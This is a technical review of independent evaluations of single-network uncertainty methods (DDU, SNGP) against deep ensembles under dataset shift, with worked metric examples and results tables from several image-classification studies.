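# Independent evaluations of feature-density uncertainty methods under dataset shift

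## Three ways to estimate uncertainty and how they are tested

Uncertainty estimation aims to give each of a neural network's predictions a number that shows how far a user can trust it. An image classifier returns a label for any input, including blurred photographs, scenes from a city absent from its training data, and objects that belong to none of its classes. The standard remedy, the deep ensemble, trains several networks and compares their outputs, which multiplies the computation required. Around 2020, several research groups proposed methods that need less computation because they use a single network. Some of these methods measure feature density, which is how typical an input's internal features are of the training data, and treat low density as high uncertainty. The best-known example, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), matched deep ensembles on several benchmarks in its developers'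 own experiments. Other researchers have since tested DDU under dataset shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, and have often found a smaller advantage.

### Features, softmax and entropy

An image classifier first passes an image through many layers to produce a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. In the Wide ResNet, a common architecture in these tests, the vector has 640 entries. A final layer then computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

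The spread of the softmax probabilities is an uncertainty estimate, usually measured by the entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y). Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Computing it requires only the probabilities the model already outputs, so another score is worth using only if it performs better.

Its weakness is that an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far the features are from the boundary between classes, not on how far they are from the training data (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*). Suppose the feature vector is a single number, and training images of cats cluster around 0 and dogs around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best softmax classifier puts its boundary at 5, where each class gets a probability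 of one half. An input at 20 is twice as far from the nearest cluster as an input at 5, yet the classifier labels it a dog with almost complete confidence.

The literature also separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data, as with a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, which feature density is meant to measure, comes from a lack of training data.

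### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training M copies of a network, by default five, each on the full training set. The copies differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which the data arrive. That turned out to be enough variety: giving each copy its own random resample of the data, a classical recipe for ensembles, made the results worse. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

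p(y|x) = (1/M) × Σ pₘ(y|x), summed over the members m.

Two common measures of an ensemble's uncertainty are the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes ambiguity with disagreement between members, and the mutual information, which isolates the disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), gives the mutual information as the entropy of the average minus the average of the members' entropies. Suppose an ensemble of two networks chooses between "cat" and "dog". If both networks give each class a probability of 0.5, the average and each member's prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, the average still has an entropy of 0.69, but each member's entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69.

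Disagreement among an ensemble's members is informative because training constrains each network mainly near its training data, and elsewhere the members extrapolate in arbitrary directions. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) show in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which introduced DDU, that a single network's softmax entropy on a foreign image can therefore be high, low or in between, depending on the random start. They also note that plain entropy has often beaten mutual information at spotting foreign images, and attribute this to the scarcity of ambiguous images in curated datasets. So the result of comparing DDU with an ensemble can depend on which of these two scores the evaluator uses for the ensemble.

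*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) largely established ensembles as the standard to beat. It compared methods on corrupted images and other shifted data. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles kept the highest accuracy under shift, and under strong corruption their predicted probabilities also matched actual outcomes better than those of the other methods. Single networks with twice as many filters did not perform as well, so size alone did not explain the advantage. Five members were enough to get most of the benefit.

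Ensembles can also fail, because all their members can make the same mistake. In the example of cats and dogs, five networks would all place the boundary near 5 and label the input at 20 a dog. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every member is overconfident far from the data, the average is too.

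### DDU

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, one of the first outside tests, use the name "deterministic uncertainty methods" for approaches that keep a network's weights fixed and need only one run per input. DDU is the simplest of them to state:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier that has residual connections, and apply spectral normalization to its weights. (Both devices serve to keep distances between features meaningful.)
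2. Run the training set through the finished network once. For each class, compute the mean and the covariance of the feature vectors, and the class's share of the training set.
3. For a new input, compute the feature vector z and score it by q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y), summed over the classes y. Here q(z|y) is the Gaussian density with the mean and covariance of class y, and q(y) is that class's share.

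A Gaussian density falls with distance from the class mean, and it falls faster in directions where the class spreads less. In the example with cats at 0 and dogs at 10, q(z) is about 0.2 at the centre of either cluster, about 0.0000015 at the boundary, and about 4 × 10⁻²³ at 20. The input at 20, which the softmax classifier labelled with total confidence, has by far the lowest density.

In DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues use feature density alongside the softmax output. They first use the density to decide whether an input resembles the training data, with a threshold set on the training data alone. They read the softmax entropy only for inputs that pass, where a high value marks an ambiguous image and a low value an ordinary one. They keep the two measures separate because a mixture of one Gaussian per class generally cannot be both the best model of where features lie and the best model of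 which class they belong to. This separation matters for testing because the density does not change the predicted probabilities, so an input unlike the training data can have a very low density and still have a softmax confidence of 99 percent.

DDU combines existing techniques. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), a later outside benchmark, describes it as spectral normalization joined to the feature density of the Mahalanobis method, an older detector that also fits Gaussians to features. The older method shares one covariance matrix among all classes, whereas DDU estimates one for each class, which requires more data. A covariance matrix for 640 features holds 205,120 distinct numbers. CIFAR-100, a standard dataset, has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the number of features, so the raw matrix has no inverse and an implementer has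 to add a correction before computing any density.

### SNGP

SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, accounts for an input's distance from the training data in the prediction itself. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Without any data, the function's value at every point has mean zero and a fixed variance. Each training example constrains the function's value nearby, and its influence fades with distance. SNGP measures the distance between feature vectors h and h′, and the influence follows exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.000004 at distance 5.

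An exact Gaussian process is impractical for large datasets because the computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples. The 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues therefore replaces the network's last layer with an approximation. The features pass through a fixed matrix of random numbers and then a cosine, which gives 1,024 new values in their experiments, and the network learns one set of weights on these values for each class. Training otherwise proceeds as usual, but the final pass over the data also builds a matrix that records which regions of feature space the training examples cover. For a new input, the layer returns a mean and a variance for the logit.

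In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues divide each logit by √(1 + λ × variance), with λ commonly set to π/8, before applying the softmax. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the leading class gets a probability of 0.98 when the variance is zero and 0.79 when it is 20. Far from all training data, the mean logits go to zero and the variance rises to its maximum, so the prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes. Liu and colleagues intended this, and they prove that, for a broad family of scoring rules, equal probabilities give the best worst-case score where nothing is known about the label.

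Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) criticize the approximation in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They argue that a layer with a fixed number of random features becomes too certain as the dataset grows, even in regions without any data. In their one-dimensional demonstration, the uncertainty band in an empty region is wide after 1,000 training points and very narrow after a million. They are promoting a competing Gaussian-process method, but their objection is mathematical and does not depend on that method.

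### Feature collapse and spectral normalization

DDU and SNGP both fail if the network has already discarded whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar input from the training data. Training only requires a network to separate its classes, so its layers can map a very different input onto the features of a known class, a problem called feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional task in which an unconstrained network maps the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated area lands on top of the class data. Spectral normalization counters collapse by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen cap. The cap keeps features from overreacting to small changes, but protecting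 against collapse also requires residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor α below 1, the block can shrink the distance between two inputs to no less than 1 − α of its original size. This guarantee is loose, since ten blocks with α = 0.5 may still shrink a distance to about a thousandth. In at least one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues set the cap to 3, where the guarantee does not apply. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that distances cannot be preserved exactly, because a feature vector has fewer entries than the image it came from. Spectral normalization is therefore best understood as encouraging informative distances, and experiments are needed to test whether it does so well enough.

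### Kinds of shift

Ovadia and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the input changes but its correct label is still one of the model's classes, from inputs whose correct label is not among those classes. For example, a photograph of a dog taken in fog should still be labeled "dog". Evaluators usually simulate covariate shift with the artificial corruptions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, such as noise and blur, each at five severities. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types at all five severities, producing 80 distorted copies of each test set. The corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are called CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Because severity rises in steps, an evaluator can check whether uncertainty rises with the error rate.

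Inputs from a source other than the training distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. In these tests they mostly belong to new classes, and it matters how similar those classes are to the old ones. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, Liu and colleagues use the house numbers in the SVHN dataset as the standard test and the images in CIFAR-100 as the difficult one. House numbers are far-OOD because they look nothing like the training images. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because some of its classes resemble those in CIFAR-10. For example, it has a class for pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has one for trucks. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to illustrate a limit of their theory. Giving every class equal probability is the cautious answer when the new class could be anything, but "truck" is a reasonable answer for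 a pickup truck.

A model's prediction is always wrong for an image from a new class, because the correct label is not among its options, but it may well be right for a corrupted image, and often is when the corruption is mild. A method that flags every unusual input is therefore right to flag images from new classes but may reject many correct predictions on corrupted ones.

### Shift detection, error ranking and probability calibration

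Evaluators use the word "uncertainty" for three properties, and a method can have one without the others.

Shift detection means telling shifted or foreign inputs from ordinary ones, whether or not the model gets them right. Mucsányi and colleagues, for instance, mix equal numbers of clean and corrupted ImageNet images and check whether the corrupted ones receive higher uncertainty. Error ranking means giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones, which users need if they want to send doubtful cases to a human. Probability calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed share of correct predictions. For example, about 80 percent of predictions made with 80 percent confidence should be correct.

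Postels and colleagues give the clearest reason to distinguish shift detection from error ranking. A detector can find shifted inputs without taking the classifier into account. A simple blur meter, for example, could perfectly separate blurred images from sharp ones. Error ranking has to take the classifier into account, because two classifiers make different mistakes on the same images. Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the relation between uncertainty and correctness, which they score with a ranking measure called rAULC, so the term refers to error ranking rather than probability calibration.

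The common yardstick for shift detection and error ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The groups are shifted and clean inputs for shift detection, and wrong and correct predictions for error ranking. Four predictions are enough to show how far the results can part:

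| Input | Prediction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| clean | correct | 1 |
| clean | wrong | 2 |
| shifted | wrong | 3 |
| shifted | correct | 4 |

For shift detection, the shifted inputs have uncertainties 3 and 4 and the clean ones 1 and 2. The shifted input has the higher uncertainty in all four pairings of a shifted input with a clean one, so the AUROC is 1.0. For error ranking on the same four inputs, the wrong predictions have uncertainties 2 and 3 and the correct ones 1 and 4. Both wrong predictions rank above the 1 but below the 4, so only two of the four pairings are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

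Error ranking also depends on which inputs are pooled. Among the clean inputs alone, the wrong prediction ranks above the correct one, so the AUROC is 1, while among the shifted inputs alone the order is reversed and the AUROC is 0. An error-ranking figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the evaluator pooled clean and shifted data.

AUROC depends only on order. Replacing the uncertainties 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 10, 20, 30 and 40 would change nothing, and so AUROC cannot measure probability calibration. The usual measure for that is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence and, in each bin, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

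ECE = Σ (|B|/N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|, summed over the bins B, where |B| is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total number of predictions.

Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.8. The remaining 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 24 are correct, an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

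A low ECE does not show that a model is useful. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 on every image is right a tenth of the time and has an ECE of zero. Ovadia and colleagues note this flaw and ECE's sensitivity to the choice of bins. They also found that good calibration on ordinary data did not ensure good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, gave low calibration error under mild corruption but much higher error as severity rose.

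ECE does not compare the three methods on equal terms. Ensembles and SNGP change the probabilities used to calculate it. DDU leaves the softmax output unchanged, and its feature density is not a probability of being correct, so its ECE is that of a single spectrally normalized network. A DDU model could therefore use feature density to detect every corrupted image while its softmax probabilities remained badly overconfident for all of them.

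### What counts as an independent evaluation

This report calls an evaluation independent if nobody who developed the method under test took part in it. Evaluators may still include their own methods in the comparison, as Postels and colleagues do with MIR, a density method that regularizes its features by making the network reconstruct its input. The DDU paper is therefore an independent test of SNGP, though hardly a disinterested one, because it proposes a competing method. The Ovadia benchmark is not an independent test of deep ensembles, because Balaji Lakshminarayanan is an author of both the benchmark and the deep ensembles paper (and of both SNGP papers).

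Surveys can hide the difference. Gillis and Trappenberg give DDU and two related methods their highest rating for OOD detection, the same as deep ensembles, but the evidence they cite is a paper by DDU's developers. They acknowledge that such ratings are only indicative and recommend checking them with standardized test suites.

Outside tests can also mislead, because an evaluator who tunes a method badly will report a poor result. To reduce this risk, Mucsányi and colleagues reimplement every method in one codebase and, on ImageNet, start from the same pretrained network. They search for good settings for each method and repeat the best ones with five random seeds. Even so, settings that suit one kind of shift may not suit another.

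## 2019 to 2021: What the single-model papers reported

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made graded corruption a standard test of uncertainty. Later papers on SNGP and DDU both reported tests on artificially corrupted images. Liu and colleagues measured how well SNGP's confidence matched its accuracy as the images got worse, while Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well DDU could tell corrupted images from clean ones.

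### Graded corruption as a test of confidence

Ovadia and colleagues wanted a model's confidence to fall with its accuracy as inputs moved away from the training data. A user could then see the model getting worse without collecting new labels. For the image tests, they trained a 20-layer network on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images and a 50-layer network on uncorrupted ImageNet images, then ran each network on all 80 corrupted copies of its test set. They compared up to seven methods and gave each ensemble ten members.

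The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) for four of those methods. Half of the corrupted test sets have an error below the median and three quarters have one below the 75th percentile, so the 75th percentile column reflects the harder corruptions. Monte Carlo dropout averages many predictions from one network, switching off a random selection of its units for each prediction.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
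|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ten-member ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble at the CIFAR-10 median, but the ensemble did much better on the harder corruptions. The ensemble also had the lowest median Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) on both datasets. It scored 0.299 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on ImageNet, compared with 0.425 and 0.733 for the single network.

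Temperature scaling is the clearest case of calibration on clean data that does not carry over to shifted data, because its constant stays the same when accuracy drops. Suppose a network is right on 96 percent of clean images and the constant brings its average confidence to 0.96. If noise then cuts its accuracy to 50 percent but its average confidence only to 0.75, its calibration error is at least 0.25. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in a dataset of online advertisements by replacing category values with random ones, and temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score there than no scaling.

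Ensembles did not perform best in every test. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over the network's weights had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but performed best under strong shift. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60 percent of the category values were random. In a test that mixed DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, even the ensemble, which was the best method, was right less than 65 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 90 percent.

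The benchmark was a natural test for SNGP but not for DDU. Ovadia and colleagues excluded methods that add a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs, because they thought it hard to compare these fairly with methods that only produce probabilities. DDU's feature density is such a detector. They did test a Gaussian-process last layer on CIFAR-10, but it did no better than two other methods that modify only the last layer, and both of those did worse than the unmodified network on corrupted images. SNGP uses a different Gaussian-process approximation and also applies spectral normalization to the layers below.

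### SNGP on corrupted images

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on a Wide ResNet-28-10, a larger network than Ovadia's, with 15 types of corruption at five severities. They averaged the results over ten random seeds and also tested spectral normalization and the Gaussian-process layer separately. The last column of the CIFAR-10 results below is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Lower is better, and a model scores badly if it gives the correct class very little probability.

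| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Negative log-likelihood, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.0 | 72.9 | 0.023 | 0.153 | 1.059 |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0 | 72.5 | 0.025 | 0.178 | 1.306 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9 | 71.7 | 0.029 | 0.175 | 1.380 |
| SNGP | 95.9 | 74.6 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.935 |
| Ten-member ensemble | 96.6 | 77.9 | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.815 |

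SNGP almost matched the ensemble's calibration on corrupted images, at about a sixth of the ensemble's running time per image. Its accuracy was only 1.7 points higher than the single network's, while the ensemble's was 5.0 points higher.

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, SNGP's confidence was the closest to its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.117, compared with 0.138 for the ensemble and 0.239 for the single network. But the ensemble gave the correct class a higher probability, with a geometric mean of about 10 percent compared with 7 percent for SNGP (negative log-likelihoods of 2.281 and 2.626).

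In the CIFAR-10 table, each of SNGP's two components worsens calibration under corruption when used alone, and only the combination improves it. This fits the theory that a distance-aware last layer needs features that preserve distance. However, the theory's guarantee requires a spectral norm below 1, and Liu and colleagues set the cap to 6 for this network because tighter caps hurt accuracy. They acknowledge that some other mechanism may be at work, and their later results support this. When they repeated the experiment in 2022, SNGP again improved calibration, but adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian-process layer made almost no difference. The layer alone had an ECE of 0.100 on corrupted CIFAR-10, against 0.099 for full SNGP, and on CIFAR-100 the figures were 0.059 and 0.060. In that version, they also fitted the scale of the layer's variance on held-out data, which acts much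 like temperature scaling.

SNGP also did well at detecting unfamiliar classes. Liu and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarizes the share of flagged images that are really unfamiliar as the detector flags more images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, SNGP scored 0.990 on SVHN, against 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.781 for the single network. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 0.905, 0.888 and 0.835. These scores cannot be compared with AUROC scores, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an AUPR equal to the share of unfamiliar images in the test data.

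Liu and colleagues also used an unusual uncertainty score. For K classes, they computed K / (K + Σ exp(logit)), which depends on the overall size of the logits, information that softmax discards. If one of ten classes has a logit of 4 and the other nine have 0, the leading class gets a probability of 0.86 and the uncertainty score is 0.14. Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the score to 0.90. Liu and colleagues found that this score works better for distance-aware models, whose logits shrink far from the training data.

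### DDU on ambiguous images and unfamiliar classes

Mukhoti and colleagues began with active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects unlabeled images for a person to label. A good uncertainty score should be high for images unlike those already labeled and low for ones that are merely ambiguous. On ordinary handwritten digits, DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90 percent accuracy. The softmax baseline needed 245, and a three-member ensemble needed 155 with mutual information as its score or 185 with entropy. The difference between DDU and softmax was larger when they added 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. DDU reached 70 percent accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax never got much beyond 50 percent. This is good evidence that density can separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, but the experiment included nothing like a camera image that gradually degrades.

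The main evidence for DDU was that it could detect classes absent from the training set. The table gives AUROC in percent for a Wide ResNet-28-10, averaged over 25 runs. Each ensemble has five members. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Training set and foreign set | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
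| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.44 | 94.0 | 97.86 | 97.73 | 97.18 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | 91.13 | 91.34 | 92.13 | 91.33 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 88.42 | 89.97 | 91.07 | 90.06 | 90.90 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 77.42 | 85.71 | 87.53 | 79.54 | 77.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 81.53 | 78.85 | 83.13 | 82.95 | 82.82 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, DDU scored almost four points higher than SNGP on the far-OOD test and matched the ensemble. On the near-OOD test, which used CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, DDU scored only 0.21 points higher than SNGP, and the ensemble's entropy scored higher than both.

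The table gives DDU's result as 91.34 ± 0.04 and SNGP's as 91.13 ± 0.15 but doesn't define the ±, so it is unclear whether the 0.21-point gap is noise. If these are standard errors, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. If they are standard deviations across the 25 runs, the gap is probably real, but it means DDU orders only two more pairs of images correctly out of every thousand. Mukhoti and colleagues found a larger near-OOD lead for DDU over SNGP on the other three architectures they tried, from 0.66 points on a ResNet-50 to 1.98 on a DenseNet-121. On those architectures, DDU was within 0.2 points of the better ensemble score.

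SNGP may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison, because Mukhoti and colleagues scored it by the entropy of its predictions rather than the logit-based score its developers preferred. In their table, it does slightly worse than plain softmax on SVHN, the test where its developers had reported their most impressive result. The choice of score cannot fully explain this, because SNGP's developers switched to AUROC and ordinary softmax confidence in 2022 and still got 96.0 for SNGP on SVHN, against 94.6 for a single network. SNGP did better when its own developers tested it than when the developers of a competing method did, which is a good reason to want tests by people who developed neither.

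DDU's largest lead over the ensemble, eight points or more, came with CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the foreign set. This lead depends heavily on the architecture. On a DenseNet-121, DDU scored 88.44 and the ensemble 88.36. DDU's ten-point gain over plain softmax in the table also came mostly from changing the network. The spectrally normalized network's own softmax entropy scored 85.37, which accounts for about eight of the ten points, and replacing entropy with density added only about two. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the foreign set, replacing entropy with density added 1.32 points.

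The CIFAR-100 result depends heavily on using a separate covariance matrix for each class. Sharing one matrix across all classes, as the older Mahalanobis method does, lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 91.34 to 82.90, which is worse than softmax entropy, but raised it slightly on SVHN, from 97.86 to 98.41. The house numbers in SVHN are so different from the animals and vehicles in the training data that a crude description of the training features is enough to exclude them, while classes that resemble the training classes require a more exact description.

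### ImageNet-O

In a larger-scale test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained on ImageNet and used ImageNet-O as the out-of-distribution set. ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who assembled it, kept only images that a ResNet-50 had assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, which removed the images that softmax confidence would have detected. An AUROC near 50 should therefore be expected for the softmax baseline, particularly with another ResNet-50, and a score that does not rely on softmax confidence has an advantage.

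Mukhoti and colleagues reported considerably better results in the CVPR 2023 version of their paper than in the 2021 version. The ensembles have three members.

| Network and version | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2021 | 50.65 | 59.44 | 51.19 | 55.46 |
| ResNet-50, 2023 | 51.42 | 71.29 | 60.3 | 62.43 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2021 | 50.44 | 63.15 | 51.83 | 57.98 |
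| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2023 | 52.71 | 73.12 | 60.45 | 64.81 |
| VGG-16, 2021 | 50.51 | 51.73 | 51.89 | 56.56 |
| VGG-16, 2023 | 50.67 | 54.32 | 58.74 | 60.56 |

On the ResNet-50, DDU's lead over the ensemble's mutual information grew from 4 points to almost 9 between the two versions. The accuracies and calibration errors are identical, so the networks were probably the same and something in the handling of ImageNet-O changed. Citations of 59.44 and 71.29 refer to the same experiment.

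Softmax entropy is close to chance on all three architectures, including VGG-16, whose design is very different from that of the ResNet-50 Hendrycks and colleagues used to filter the images. Images that fool one network apparently tend to fool others. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, is also the only architecture on which DDU does worse than the ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as evidence that density needs features that have not collapsed. The ResNet results show that density captures information that softmax entropy misses, but because the images were filtered, they are a poor guide to how much density would add on unfiltered, unfamiliar photographs.

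### What the CIFAR-10-C figure measures

Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU distinguished corrupted from clean CIFAR-10 images better than the other single-network methods did. They give the results only as curves of AUROC against corruption severity for four architectures, with each AUROC averaged over the types of corruption. They class the corrupted images as out-of-distribution, along with house numbers and the classes of CIFAR-100.

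This figure measures shift detection, so it would be the same whether the classifier got every corrupted image right or every one wrong. Suppose the classifier still labels 92 of 100 mildly blurred images correctly. A detector that flags all 100 and no clean ones gets a perfect AUROC, but a user who rejects the flagged images loses 92 correct predictions to avoid 8 wrong ones.

The results behind the averages also differ widely between corruptions. On the Wide ResNet, strong Gaussian noise is almost perfectly detectable, while no method scores much above 0.65 for changes in brightness, even at the highest severity. A low score for brightness is not necessarily a fault, because a user would prefer no alarm for a brightened truck that the classifier still recognizes.

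The CIFAR-10 calibration figures in DDU's main table are for clean test images after temperature scaling. The ECE is 0.85 percent for DDU, 0.85 percent for an ordinary softmax network, 0.76 percent for the ensemble and 1.8 percent for SNGP. Ovadia and colleagues had shown that calibration in this setting is a poor guide to calibration under shift. Mukhoti and colleagues do not report calibration error on corrupted images, or any test of whether density ranks the classifier's errors on those images.

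Mukhoti and colleagues come closest to testing error ranking in an experiment on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Using the Pascal VOC dataset, they marked pixels as certain or uncertain at a range of thresholds. They computed how often certain pixels were correct, how often wrong pixels were marked uncertain, and how often a pixel was either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. DDU beat softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and a three-member ensemble on all three measures. The ensemble was a weak baseline in one respect, because it segmented the images no better than a single network did. Its mean overlap with the correct regions was 78.47 percent, against 78.53 for the single network. The photographs were ordinary validation images with no added corruption, so the experiment supports density as a guide to errors on familiar data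 but does not test it under shift.

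## 2021 to 2022: An outside test on corrupted images and driving scenes

Mukhoti and colleagues had shown that DDU can tell corrupted images from clean ones, but had not shown whether it assigns the lowest density to the corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this, first in a 2021 preprint and then, with larger datasets, in a paper at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. In most of their experiments, DDU was worse at ranking errors than both a deep ensemble and the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. However, their version of DDU was far worse at detecting foreign images than the original, so some of the deficit may come from the replication.

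The comparison covered the single-network methods DDU, SNGP, MIR, DUQ and DUE. DUQ measures the distance from an input's features to a center for each class, and DUE is the Gaussian-process method that van Amersfoort and colleagues promote. The baselines were softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks. Postels and colleagues scored dropout and ensembles by mutual information, SNGP by the logit-based score its developers prefer, and DDU by feature density alone.

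### Measuring error ranking with rAULC

Postels and colleagues could not use expected calibration error or the Brier score, because both require probabilities, which density does not provide. They used AUROC and a measure of their own, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predictions from least to most uncertain and finds the accuracy F(q) among the least uncertain fraction q of them, for a series of evenly spaced fractions. A useful score makes F(q) high when q is small. The evaluator then divides each F(q) by F_R(q), the accuracy expected from a random order, which is simply the overall accuracy. Averaging these ratios and subtracting 1 gives the area under the lift curve:

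AULC = −1 + Σ s × F(qᵢ) / F_R(qᵢ), summed over the fractions qᵢ, where s is the step from one fraction to the next.

The rAULC is this number divided by the AULC of a perfect order, which puts every correct prediction before every wrong one. A random order scores 0 on average and a perfect order scores 1.

Suppose a classifier makes four predictions that, in order of increasing uncertainty, are right, right, wrong and right. Its overall accuracy is 0.75.

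| Least uncertain fraction | Accuracy F(q) | F(q) / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 3/4 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| All | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The ratios average 1.139, so the AULC is 0.139. The best possible order puts the wrong prediction last and has an AULC of 0.25, so the rAULC is 0.139 / 0.25, or 0.56.

Mistakes among the most confident predictions lower the AULC the most. In this example, moving the wrong prediction from last place to third lowers the AULC by 0.111, moving it from third to second lowers it by another 0.167, and moving it from second to first by another 0.333. Each move lowers the AUROC by one third. The rAULC is therefore more useful than the AUROC for someone who plans to act on the most confident predictions without checking them. The rAULC can also fall below −1, and is −1.44 here when the wrong prediction is in first place.

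Neither measure rewards accuracy. A classifier that is wrong half the time can have a perfect rAULC if it is more uncertain about all its wrong predictions than about any of its correct ones. Ensembles usually make fewer mistakes than single networks, but these scores don't reflect that advantage.

### Rotated digits and noisy photographs

For the 2021 version, Postels and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), then tested them on images rotated in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180 degrees. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), they trained an 18-layer ResNet and added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the test images. The table gives the rAULC, averaged over five training runs.

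| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.541 | 0.071 | 0.434 | 0.842 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.592 | 0.484 | 0.655 | 0.822 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.594 | 0.243 | 0.606 | 0.847 |
| SNGP | 0.589 | 0.347 | 0.646 | 0.845 |
| MIR | 0.724 | 0.474 | 0.550 | 0.719 |
| DDU | 0.383 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.677 |

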